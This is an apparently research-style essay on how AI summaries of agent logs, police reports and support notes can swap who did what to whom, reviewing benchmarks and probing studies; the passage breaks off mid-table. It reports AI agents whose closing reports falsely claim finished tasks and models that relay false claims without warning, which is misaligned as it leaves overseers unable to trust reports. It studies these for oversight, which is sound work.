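*From Tokens to Semantics*, by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (September 2026), lists ten types of error that a model can make when it summarizes financial text. One is "entity swap", or attributing a fact to the wrong entity. Others include flipping a negation, inventing a cause and merging two separate claims into a false one.

To provoke these errors, the researchers had a language model write 200 fictional documents of about 500 words each. Each document targeted one type of error, except for some controls that targeted none. A document meant to provoke entity swaps had to name at least three entities of the same sort close together, such as three banks or three chief executives. It also had to give them similar or related names and mix their figures together. For example, a summarizer might attribute Meridian's $2.1 billion revenue to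 Apex Corp.

Real agent logs often have this structure without anyone designing them that way. For example, build-agent, deploy-agent and test-agent have similar names, do similar jobs and appear on neighbouring lines. But the category is wider than role inversion. If Apex buys Meridian and the summary says Meridian bought Apex, that is a role inversion. A summary that attributes Meridian's revenue to Apex would get the same label, even though neither company did anything to the other.

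Pawar and colleagues don't report how often their summarizers swapped entities, because they were testing whether software can detect hallucinations from the model's own uncertainty. Their documents were designed to cause errors, so a rate based on them would exaggerate how often swaps happen in everyday use. GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice, and they counted a summary as hallucinated if it was flagged either time. This catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

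Pawar and colleagues tested one shortcut for estimating a rate, asking a model for the same summary several times and checking whether the versions disagree. They took ten versions of each summary and grouped them by meaning. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten versions landed in the same group, so disagreement gave no warning. They take this to mean that the model makes the same substitution consistently and with confidence.

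The grouping method may instead explain the matches. The researchers converted each version into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Two summaries that differ only in which bank bought the other would probably get very similar lists, so the method could have grouped them together even when one was right and the other inverted. Whether the mistake repeats or the comparison fails to detect it, ten matching summaries are poor evidence that the roles are right.

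Even the recent work lacks a separate inversion rate. There also seems to be no published count of entity swaps for the strongest models of late 2026, in finance or any other field.

### What a small error rate does to a long summary

The 50-event example in the previous section is one case of a general formula. If a summarizer inverts each event with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that a summary of *n* events contains at least one inversion is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance for a 20-event summary is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%.

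| Inversions per event | 5 events | 20 events | 100 events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 86.7% |

If sentences credited the wrong party at the DIAL-SUMMER ceiling of 5.5%, the same formula implies that about two thirds of 20-sentence summaries would contain such an error. If the true rate were a hundredth of that, about 1% of summaries would. Both rates are consistent with the evidence, but they call for very different precautions. Anthropic's 96% accuracy figure doesn't narrow the range.

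Errors probably aren't independent, though. A summarizer that mistakes build-agent for deploy-agent in one line may well do it again in others. If inversions came in groups of four at the same overall rate of 0.5% per event, only about 2.5% of 20-event summaries would be affected, instead of 9.5%, but each of those would contain four false statements that are consistent with one another. That might be worse for a reviewer. A single inversion can contradict the rest of the summary, as when Rao reinstates an AI agent that nobody had suspended, but a summary that swaps two names throughout still makes sense.

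Testing a summarizer on a small sample can also make people too confident in it. Suppose they check 300 events and find no inversions. Under the rule of three, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with no errors in *n* trials is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This approximates the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. For 300 events, the limit is 1%. At that rate, nearly one in five 20-event summaries would still contain an inversion, according to the table.

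A summarizer with a true inversion rate of 0.5% would pass this test about 22% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 events without an inversion. If they found one inversion in their 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

This also assumes that the errors are independent. If the 300 events come from 15 summaries, and each summarizer run either gets the names right or confuses them throughout, the testers have done only 15 independent checks, and the limit is about 18%. It is safer to count whole summaries. If 300 summaries of unrelated logs contain no inversions, at most about 1% of summaries of similar logs contain one, however the errors cluster within each summary.

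### A test that would settle it

Researchers could measure how often summaries invert roles directly, and it wouldn't be hard. They would write artificial logs, so that they know who did what in every line, and fill them with events that would still be plausible with the roles swapped, such as one AI agent suspending, blocking or overruling another. They would also include some events that only make sense one way round, such as Rao reinstating deploy-agent. If a summarizer gets the one-way events right and the swappable ones wrong, it is probably guessing the roles from what is plausible instead of reading them in the log.

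Each log would have a mirror image, to protect the test against lucky guesses. In the mirror image of the four-line log, build-agent and deploy-agent exchange names throughout, so line 1 becomes "deploy-agent suspended build-agent." A summarizer that assumed deployment tools are the ones that get suspended would be right about line 1 of the original and wrong about line 1 of the mirror image, and would score 50%. If a summarizer had to get both right to earn any credit, this one would score zero, and one that chose at random would score 25%.

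A second version would reverse only line 1, so that deploy-agent suspends build-agent and Rao then reinstates deploy-agent, which nobody had suspended. A summarizer biased toward coherent stories might switch the two agents back. The strangest events in a log are often the ones a safety team most needs to hear about, so a summarizer that changes them to fit without flagging it is worse than its average score suggests.

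The researchers would then vary what might plausibly make inversions more likely:

- **Voice:** the same events as active sentences, passive sentences, and separate fields for the actor and the target.
- **Length:** logs of 4, 20 and 100 events, with a fixed limit on the length of the summary, so that longer logs force more merging and cutting.
- **Number of actors:** two, four or ten. With only two, almost any mistake about who acted is an inversion. With ten, a one-sided role error is more likely.

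They should also run each log with and without an instruction to use the active voice, since Ramnath and colleagues' results come only from summaries written that way. They should have people summarize the same logs too, because an organization deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often human analysts swap the names.

FRANK's findings suggest keeping the scoring simple. Readers would see only the summary and answer questions such as "Who suspended whom at 14:05?" instead of choosing a type of error. The time identifies which suspension in the log the question is about. The researchers would compare the answers with the log and automatically sort them into correct, inverted, one-sided and impossible to tell. This measures what a reviewer would believe after reading the summary, and it detects inversions caused by a misleading "it".

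The inversion rate per event should cover only events that the summary reports with both participants. Otherwise a summarizer could improve its score by omitting events or by naming only one participant, as in "deploy-agent was suspended". Researchers should report omissions separately, along with the share of summaries that contain at least one inversion.

Three settings for each of the three factors give 27 combinations. At 300 mirrored pairs each, that is 16,200 summaries per model, not counting the runs with a different instruction. Paying people to read the summaries would cost much more than generating them, so the researchers could begin with 300 pairs of 20-event logs with four actors. If all 300 pairs were correct, the error rate for pairs of this kind would probably be at most about 1%. If several contained errors, testing the other combinations would help the researchers find out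 why.

Artificial logs contain far more reversible events than most real ones, so applying the result to a real system would also require knowing what share of that system's events are reversible. If a model inverts 1% of reversible events and these make up a third of an organization's log, it will invert about 0.3% of all events, assuming it inverts none of the others. Someone would have to measure the share of reversible events by going through real logs and counting the events in which the actor and the target could have changed places.

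## Evidence from logs, incident reports and agent transcripts

Agent logs should be easier to summarize accurately than news or chats in one respect, because most of them name the actor at every step. But they can be very long, and the same few participants, who often resemble one another, repeat the same actions, which makes summarizing them harder. In tests of models on real logs of AI agents that failed, the best methods now name the agent at fault about three times in four. These tests don't measure how often models invert roles, because deciding who is to blame is a different task from reporting who acted. Studies of customer-support notes and AI-drafted police reports come closer to measuring role inversion, but they don't count role errors separately.

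### What a log makes easier and harder

The agent logs that researchers study usually have a label naming who did something, whereas a newspaper reader works this out from the grammar. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) represents each step by its number, the AI agent that took it, and the text of what that agent wrote or did. A summarizer therefore only has to copy the name to report who took step 12.

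This format has an actor field but no target field. For line 1 of the example log, the actor field would contain "build-agent", but "deploy-agent" would appear only in the text, possibly among reasoning, tool calls and error messages. A summarizer that always copies the actor correctly can't fully invert such an event, but it can still name the wrong target, which is a one-sided role error. Security audit logs often have a target field too, so they should be safer.

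The label also applies only to the step itself. When one participant reports what another did, the summarizer still has to infer who did what to whom from the grammar, as it does in a chat.

Length and repetition make a log harder to summarize correctly. The chats behind the 24% ceiling in the previous section had two speakers each. An agent log can have five or more participants and over a hundred steps, with a planner repeatedly giving another AI agent much the same instruction. A short log with actor and target fields is therefore probably safer to summarize than a chat, but a long log that records most events in free text may well be riskier.

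### Finding the AI agent at fault

The closest thing to a direct test on agent logs uses Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failures from 127 multi-agent AI systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had a language model read each log and name the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. An algorithm assembled most of the teams of agents, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and some of these logs run to 130 steps.

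Zhang and colleagues call a mistaken action in a failed run a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. The earliest decisive error is the responsible step, and the AI agent that made it is the responsible agent. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log.

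With GPT-4o, the best method in 2025 identified the AI agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the step that caused the failure, and was right 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and on the longest ones the models almost never found the right step.

Newer methods first give the log more structure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which has a language model split the log into subtasks and sort each turn into what the AI agent observed, thought, did and got back. CHIEF then works backwards from the failure and checks whether each suspicious error started at that step or came from an earlier one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which also looks for loops in which AI agents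 repeat themselves without making progress. It narrows the log to at most four suspect steps, and a model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to attribute the failures.

These are the shares of logs for which each method named the right AI agent and the right step:

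| Method | Magentic-One, AI agent | Magentic-One, step | Generated teams, AI agent | Generated teams, step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log (2025) | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| CHIEF, its own figures | 78% | 29% | 77% | 52% |
| CHIEF, as Liao and colleagues list it | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

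CHIEF has two rows because Liao and colleagues compared methods that didn't have the correct answer to the question the AI agents were working on. CHIEF's own, higher figures presumably come from runs that had the answer, which an overseer usually won't have.

The percentages fit a test on only 28 of the Magentic-One logs. Opus 5's 82%, apparently the best result in the table, would then be 23 out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 92%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used all 184 logs. With GLM-5.2, another recent model, it identified the right AI agent in 72.3% of them and the right step in 52.7%. When asked directly, the same model scored 62.5% and 17.9%.

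Training a model specifically to find faults also helps. ASCon, which Jiang and colleagues trained this way, identified the right AI agent 81% of the time on a different collection of logs, compared with 54% and 62% for two recent general-purpose models.

Scores on newer collections can be misleadingly high. For Who&When Pro, researchers inserted an error into each run, and Deng and colleagues' method named the right AI agent in 85% of the runs they tested. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies a giveaway in one part of the collection, where inserting the error left no reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error there 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of what happened. The 85% figure excludes that part, but other giveaways could have raised it.

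Models' internal activations may also contain information about errors that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small models as they read the logs. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of the generated teams' logs. The model's own answers identified it in at most 14%, across three ways of prompting it. The classifier had learned from other Who&When logs, so it may partly have picked up what a typical mistake in that collection looks like.

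### Why blaming the wrong AI agent isn't an inversion

Deng and colleagues' method chooses a step and then looks up which AI agent took it, so it names the wrong agent only when it has chosen the wrong step. That error could come from confusion about who did what or from poor judgement about which mistake mattered, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

In the example log, the party to blame for a failure may not be the one that carried out the action. Suppose the failure is test-agent's suspension. Deploy-agent suspended test-agent in line 4, but if Rao was wrong to reinstate deploy-agent in line 3, correcting that earlier mistake would also have prevented the suspension. Under Who&When's rule, Rao would then be responsible. A model that answered "deploy-agent" would be marked wrong, even if it could correctly report who suspended whom. Another model could correctly blame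 Rao and still write in its summary that test-agent had suspended deploy-agent.

A model can also identify the right AI agent but the wrong step. Opus 5 did this in almost half of the Magentic-One logs: it identified the right agent in 82% of them but the right step in only 36%. The web-browsing agent, one of five, made more of the decisive errors than any other, so a model can score fairly well on identifying the agent by naming that one. A reviewer who relied on such an answer would open the right agent's record but look at the wrong step.

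*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible causes, not one correct answer, depending on how the reader thinks the team of agents should have worked. If an AI agent starts by writing code, one expert may say this caused the failure because the agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with it. For the paper's dataset, MP-Bench, three experts independently judged whether each step in 289 logs caused the failure and explained what the AI agent should have done. The experts differed over the steps in up to about 60% of cases.

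CHIEF's developers give the example of a team of AI agents that had to find something within a five-minute walk and failed because it ignored this limit. The orchestrator, which assigns the work, may have left the limit out of its instructions, or the web-browsing agent may have disregarded it. Wang and colleagues treat the boundary of responsibility between the two as unclear.

In and colleagues asked language models about the same log several times. The models suggested different steps, which matched the views of different experts. The researchers conclude that the models' poor reputation at this task comes from datasets that accept only one answer. This is partly convincing, because Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. But a model that gets several attempts and can match any of several accepted answers will do better even if it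 hasn't understood the log.

The log still establishes who suspended test-agent, so a test of inversions would avoid most of In and colleagues' objection. This is also a reason for summaries to separate recorded actions from judgements about cause. A reviewer can check "Deploy-agent suspended test-agent" against line 4, whereas "Rao caused the suspension" is a judgement that the log can only support or undermine.

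*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose developers trace the causes of confirmed failures before they retrain the model. Where they can, they replay the case and change the model, its instructions and its tools one at a time. If they still can't isolate the cause, they leave the case labeled "multi-cause or unknown". A summarizer that had to name a single cause for every failure would hide that uncertainty.

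### When one model relays another's account

Overseers often read a summary of summaries, as in Anthropic's two-round method. If the first model reverses who did what to whom, the error reaches the overseer unless the second model corrects it or happens to leave it out.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often this happens with false claims in general. They asked 14 models to summarize three documents each from a pool of scientific papers and nineteenth-century novels. The models couldn't read the documents, so they had to call a sub-agent, a second model that does part of the work, which returned a five-sentence summary of each one. Yang and colleagues had changed one main claim in each summary. For example, one summary said that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, used convolution instead of attention.

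The false claim appeared in the final summary 40.1% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 22.5% to 61.4%. When Yang and colleagues kept all the true claims and added a false one, the average fell to 27.3%.

However, a model that condenses fifteen sentences has to drop something, so it may have left out the false claim without rejecting it. In another test, the models had to use a sub-agent's report to answer questions about a long document, and the report contained a false claim that bore on the answer. They adopted the claim 94.7% of the time. This test more closely resembles an investigator asking a model, "Who suspended deploy-agent?"

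Yang and colleagues didn't look at swapped roles separately, but there are reasons to expect models to repeat them at least as often as other false claims. The models repeated more false claims about papers published after their training than about older ones, presumably because they had no knowledge to check the claims against. Models also have no prior knowledge of what happened in a private log. A model may notice an error when a paper on attention describes convolution, but "deploy-agent suspended build-agent" is plausible even if the roles are swapped.

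Yang and colleagues examined models' reasoning from tests with many kinds of tools. Some of it included doubts about the tool output and even the correct answer, but the model still gave the user the false one. The models rarely warned of a conflict. Instructions to verify the tools' output reduced the number of false claims the models passed on, but a model that receives only a first-round summary has nothing to verify it against.

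### From the raw trace to the explanation

Errors can also enter between an AI agent's reasoning and the account that a person reads. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels, from the deepest up: the model's internal computation; the raw trace, which is the reasoning the model writes before its answer; a processed trace, such as the "thinking summary" that some companies show in place of the raw one; and the explanation in a report or on a screen.

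Li and colleagues argue that each step up can lose information an overseer needs. A summary of the raw trace may leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may favour clarity or persuasion over accuracy. Their experiments cover only the two deepest levels, so they have no measurements to support these claims.

Such a loss could change who is reported as doing what. Suppose an AI agent investigating the example log writes, "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent. No, the actor field has build-agent, so it was the other way round." If a summarizer keeps the first sentence and drops the second as backtracking, the summary inverts the roles. If it writes "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent", the summary is correct, but the reviewer doesn't learn that the investigator nearly got it wrong.

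Sometimes the raw trace is already misleading about who contributed what. *XYEval* (2026) gave AI agents bad advice from a user and found that they sometimes adopted it as their own idea, writing "My proposed fix" where they should have written "The user suggested". This is the reverse of Dwyer's cases, in which Claude credited its own words to the user. A summarizer relying on such a passage would report that the AI agent came up with the bad idea, and only the user's earlier message could correct the error.

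An AI agent's closing report is another weak source, because it may claim that the agent finished a task that it didn't. *MCAIR* (2026) treats a false claim of this kind as a mismatch between the report and the recorded steps, without assuming intent to deceive. As with the chats in the previous section, a summary should attribute a claim of completion to the agent and not state it as fact.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method for explaining what an AI agent did. The first step converts the trace into a structured report that separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned. The report can mark a task requirement as satisfied only if it points to supporting evidence in the trace. A model then writes the explanation from the report. Both human and AI judges rated these explanations as more faithful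 than ones a model wrote directly from the trace. But the judges scored overall faithfulness, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with who did what.

### Notes on customer support

Airbnb has measured summaries in everyday use, and its definition of accuracy explicitly covers actions. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes notes while the company's human support workers (the "agents" of the title) deal with guests and hosts. The next worker on the case reads the notes instead of the whole conversation, much as an overseer would.

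Wu and colleagues count a note as truthful if it correctly reports the customer's problem, the worker's promises and the worker's other actions. GPT-4o judged 1,200 cases and gave the notes an average of 0.996 out of 1. That score is probably too generous, because on a sample that an expert had also checked, GPT-4o caught only about 73% of the untruthful summaries. Human annotators caught about 46%.

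Human annotators gave a lower score, 0.917, to English summaries that seem to come from an earlier version of the system, and 0.801 to the workers' own notes. The model's summaries also scored higher than the workers' notes in French and Spanish. So even if a twelfth of the model's summaries were flawed, replacing them with notes by busy workers would have made matters worse, and the same could be true of incident logs.

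The GPT-4o judge has to check whether the summary assigns everyone the correct role, such as guest, host or support worker. Wu and colleagues don't report the results of this check separately. The check also can't catch every mix-up, because the instructions tell the judge to focus on roles and not on whether the names are right. A summary that credited one support worker's promise to another would presumably pass, because both are support workers. Similarly, a check that covered only whether build-agent and deploy-agent were AI agents could miss a summary that swapped them.

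Inversions are probably easier to spot in summaries of support conversations than in summaries of agent logs. If a guest asks for a refund and a worker grants it, few readers would believe a summary that swapped them. Disputes between guests and hosts are riskier, since either could have cancelled the booking.

The system also receives all its earlier notes, along with the conversation, each time it writes a new one, so an uncorrected mistake in the second note is still in its input when it writes the ninth. Workers can correct a note as soon as it appears, and the model then continues from the corrected version. An automatic summary of an agent log may have no reader at that stage to correct it.

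### Police reports drafted by AI

Police reports resemble the records that overseers read. They describe people acting on one another, often in events where the roles could be swapped, such as a fight in which either person could have thrown the first punch. Prosecutors and insurers who weren't there rely on the account. Some products turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Unlike an agent log, the recording has no field identifying who performed each action.

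The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes tests of three kinds of AI at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025. In one assault case, the information given to the AI said that the victim was not transported to a medical facility, but not why or who decided this. The AI's draft attributed the decision to the victim, stating that the victim had refused to go. A lawyer could use that statement to argue that the injuries weren't serious.

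Other errors put the wrong people or words into the scene. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a case in Heber City, where Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background and the draft said the officer turned into a frog. That error is obvious, but if the film had been a crime drama, the draft might have attributed a character's threat or confession to someone in the room. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, found an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene.

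The Carnegie Mellon researchers then asked experienced officers to correct reports that contained deliberate errors, and the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. Some of the errors were "event swaps", but these put events in the wrong order without changing who did what. The results therefore don't show how often officers would notice that a report had swapped the attacker and the victim.

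None of these accounts gives a rate of role errors, and finished reports would be a poor source for one. According to the Kiowa County Press, officers who used Axon's Draft One pasted its text into reports they presented as their own, so their chiefs couldn't tell which reports AI had drafted. Officers also fix some errors before they file. Techdirt recounts a study in Manchester, New Hampshire, in which Draft One saved no time because officers spent so long correcting inaccuracies, cutting irrelevant details and adding facts it had missed.

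Researchers would need the original drafts to count the AI's errors. California now requires police agencies to keep these drafts, along with a record of later changes. Police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried a monthly audit that compares AI-generated reports with the video. If researchers did the same with California's drafts, they could count errors about who did what to whom before and after the officer's edits, and so measure the software's performance separately from the officer's.

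## Whether models represent who did what to whom

Audits like these could show how often a model swaps two participants, but not why. The model may not represent who did what in the source, or it may represent this correctly but fail to use it when writing the summary. In the second case, overseers might be able to recover the correct information by asking the model directly or by examining its internal activity.

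For recent models and short sentences, the evidence mostly favours the second explanation. Support for the first comes mainly from studies of models that are small, old or both. None of this research tested summaries, though, and a model that handles one sentence well may still confuse who did what to whom across a hundred sentences.

### A sentence and its role-swapped twin

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, examined the internal activity of four models instead of asking them questions, because a model can answer correctly by a shortcut, such as picking whoever is more likely to do the action, or answer wrongly because it misunderstood the question. BERT and GPT-2 had a little over 100 million parameters each (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), while Llama 2 had 7 billion and Persimmon had 8 billion. All four had learned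 only to predict words, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The first experiment started from 94 simple sentences about reversible events, such as "The lawyer saved the author." Each had four variants:

| | Active | Passive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Roles swapped | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

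As a model processes a sentence, its hidden units produce a long list of numbers at each layer. Denning and colleagues compared the list for each original sentence with the lists for its variants, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If roles mattered most, "The lawyer saved the author" would be closer to "The author was saved by the lawyer" than to "The author saved the lawyer." In all four models, the role-swapped sentence was closer. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where it still held for an estimated 77% to 91% of sentences.

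People showed the opposite pattern, rating the passive version as much more similar to the original than the role-swapped one. The researchers asked 117 participants to rate pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical), without telling them to look out for roles. Participants rated the role-swapped sentence about as different from the original as the variant that also changed the words and the voice.

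This suggests that any method relying on overall similarity, including embedding-based checkers, may miss role swaps. But it doesn't show that the models failed to represent who did what to whom. The original sentence and its role-swapped version have the same words and grammar, so the models' activity would be similar for both even if a few hidden units encoded the roles perfectly.

The second experiment looked for such units. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences in 50 sets. In one set, either a man gave a woman some milk or she gave it to him, in 12 grammatical forms that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man." (They treat the receiver as the patient, though under PropBank the patient would be the milk.) They trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden activity for two sentences whether the same person did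 the giving in both. They trained it on ten of the forms and tested it on the other two, which ruled out shortcuts such as looking for the word "by".

The classifier scored below 60% on nearly every layer of every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Its best average, on a layer of GPT-2, was between 59% and 67%. On that layer, its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which forms the researchers held back, so it had probably learned quirks of particular forms.

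The researchers had more success with attention heads, the parts of a model that set how much each word influences how the others are processed. BERT has 144 of them, and the classifier judged 79% of pairs correctly using the best one. As a rough comparison, about 70% of people rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with swapped ones. When processing the verb, this head gave more weight to the giver than to the receiver in most of the forms, wherever the giver appeared in the sentence.

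So BERT could extract the roles, but they had little influence on its hidden units. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how attention heads might extract the roles in a passive sentence. In two early heads of GPT-2, the word "by" attends strongly to the verb before it, and may pass that information to the start of the next phrase. In "Deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent," this would mark build-agent as the doer.

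Denning and colleagues' results provide little evidence about modern summarizers. The researchers deliberately left out models with assistant training and never tested what the four models would write. Their classifier could find only simple (linear) patterns, and it mostly received activity from only a single point in the sentence. They could test attention heads only in BERT, which processes a sentence in both directions, whereas the models that write summaries process it from left to right.

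### What newer models hold and what they answer

Word prediction alone seems to teach a model something about who did what to whom. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia text. They then froze the main part of each model, so that it couldn't learn anything new about roles, and trained a simple readout to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. The readout scored 36 to 45 out of 100, compared with 24 to 26 when the frozen part was untrained. Training the whole model on the questions raised the scores to between 45 and 66, which suggests that much of the skill came from direct training.

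These questions were easier than the ones an overseer would ask. Some were about when or where something happened, and many of the events can't have been reversible. In "the dog took a walk", for example, the meanings of the words are enough to show who did what, without grammar.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, used reversible events and much larger models. Their 2,400 sentences paired a doctor with a nurse, a teacher with a student and a driver with a passenger, and varied which participant was the doer and which came first. They trained a classifier to identify the roles from the models' activity at the end of each sentence, and also asked the models questions such as "Who treated someone?" The models had the sentence in their context when they answered, unlike in the reversal curse, where a model has to recall a fact from its training.

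The classifier found the right roles 98% to 99% of the time in all three models. The models' own answers were right 79% of the time for Qwen3.6-27B, 88% for Gemma-3-12B and 99% for Gemma-3-27B-IT. So the roles seem to have been available in Qwen for many of the sentences it got wrong.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can represent who did what to whom without using that information, but it has two weaknesses. First, Qwen and the smaller Gemma are base models, which haven't learned to answer questions, so some of their mistakes may come from difficulty with the task rather than with the roles. The larger Gemma, the only one of the three with assistant training, made almost no mistakes, though its size may be part of the reason. Second, the classifier did much worse on pairs of people it hadn't been trained on, which could limit its use as a monitor.

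*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) found a similar gap in models that process both images and text. InternVL3.5-8B could almost always tell which of two people in a picture was doing the pushing or kicking, and it always identified the doer in the matching Japanese sentences. But when asked whether a sentence that put the person acted on before the doer described the picture, it was right only 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Part of the problem was that it tended to agree, accepting 95% of the sentences. Using other examples to set a stricter threshold for acceptance raised accuracy to about 88%.

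Abtahi and Maksud also tried telling models to identify the doer in the picture and the doer in the sentence before comparing the two. This didn't reliably help and often made results worse. Asking for each doer separately and comparing the answers with ordinary code worked much better for models that could answer both questions.

### An unlikely doer

Errors become more common under certain conditions, and one worked example from Dawlah and colleagues illustrates two of them. After each sentence, the model had to complete "Who treated someone? Answer: The". These are the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

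| Sentence | "doctor" | "lawyer" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% |

The model gives the right answer the highest probability every time, but that probability is much lower when the lawyer does the treating, presumably because treating people is a doctor's job. The passive lowers it further. If the model sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would get the last sentence wrong more than a quarter of the time.

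A summarizer with the same leaning could turn "The AI agent blocked the monitor", possibly a serious incident, into "The monitor blocked the AI agent", which describes a safety control working as intended.

Leading models seem good at identifying who did what to whom in plain text, even when the event is unusual. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, created 400 pictures of reversed scenes, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger, and had models choose between the normal description and the reversed one. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 were right 81% to 89% of the time, and people about 95%. Smaller open models without step-by-step reasoning scored 33% to 48%, mostly well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they tended to choose what usually happens over what the picture showed. When Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 were given the written description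 behind each picture instead, they were right about 98% of the time. Their errors therefore came mainly from misreading the pictures, which could still matter for a summarizer that works from screenshots.

Plain text may be harder for a model to interpret while it does another task. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models rejected the literal meaning of implausible sentences much more often when they had to do a calculation while answering questions about them. A summarizer also has several tasks at once, since it must choose, order and condense events as it writes. If those tasks compete in the same way, tests with one sentence and one question will make summarizers look safer than they are.

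### Passives and other patient-first sentences

In the text-only part of *ROLECUE*, models read a sentence about a person in red and a person in blue and had to say which one performed the action. Either could plausibly push, kick or carry the other. In the hard version, the person acted on came first, as in "Blue is pushed by red." Because there were only two people to choose from, every wrong answer was a role inversion.

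Qwen3-VL-8B got 4 of the 24 English sentences right, MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 11%, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 36%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the lowest scores suggest that those models took the first person mentioned as the doer. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 77% and Gemma-4-12B-it scored 88%. The three largest models, with 32 to 38 billion parameters, got every English sentence right.

Size didn't predict accuracy in every language. One of those three, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 36% on the German sentences. Qwen3-VL-8B, which did so badly in English, was perfect in Japanese, Turkish and Korean, and it handled English passives much better when it could compare them with a picture. It could evidently identify a doer mentioned second in some settings but not in others, which again looks more like a failure to use the information than a complete lack of it. Abtahi and Maksud also tested three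 versions of GPT-5.6, which generally scored high.

Unfamiliar verbs may make passives harder for models. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested people and models on sentences with the invented verb "blorked". People were about equally accurate on active and passive sentences, but the models did reliably worse on the passives. Software logs contain many verbs with specialized meanings, such as "cordoned" for machines and "evicted" for the programs on them. Models have surely seen those two, but logs from a company's own tools may contain verbs that models haven't seen.

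These tests cover only passives that a model reads, not ones it writes. They do suggest that a small model shortening someone else's passive-heavy summary could reverse events that the summary got right.

### Nested clauses and similar participants

A summary could naturally combine lines 1 and 4 of the example log as "Deploy-agent, which build-agent had suspended, suspended test-agent." This sentence places one event inside another, so the reader has to match three names with two identical verbs. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) measured the effect of deeper nesting, using 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half described plausible events, such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced." The rest had the same structure but gave participants the wrong actions, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted."

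When asked who did something to a participant, three models without step-by-step reasoning averaged 74.6% on the plausible sentences and 59.5% on the implausible ones. Here are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the easiest questions, which asked what a participant did or who did something to it, with reasoning off and on:

| Nested clauses | Plausible, off | Implausible, off | Plausible, on | Implausible, on |
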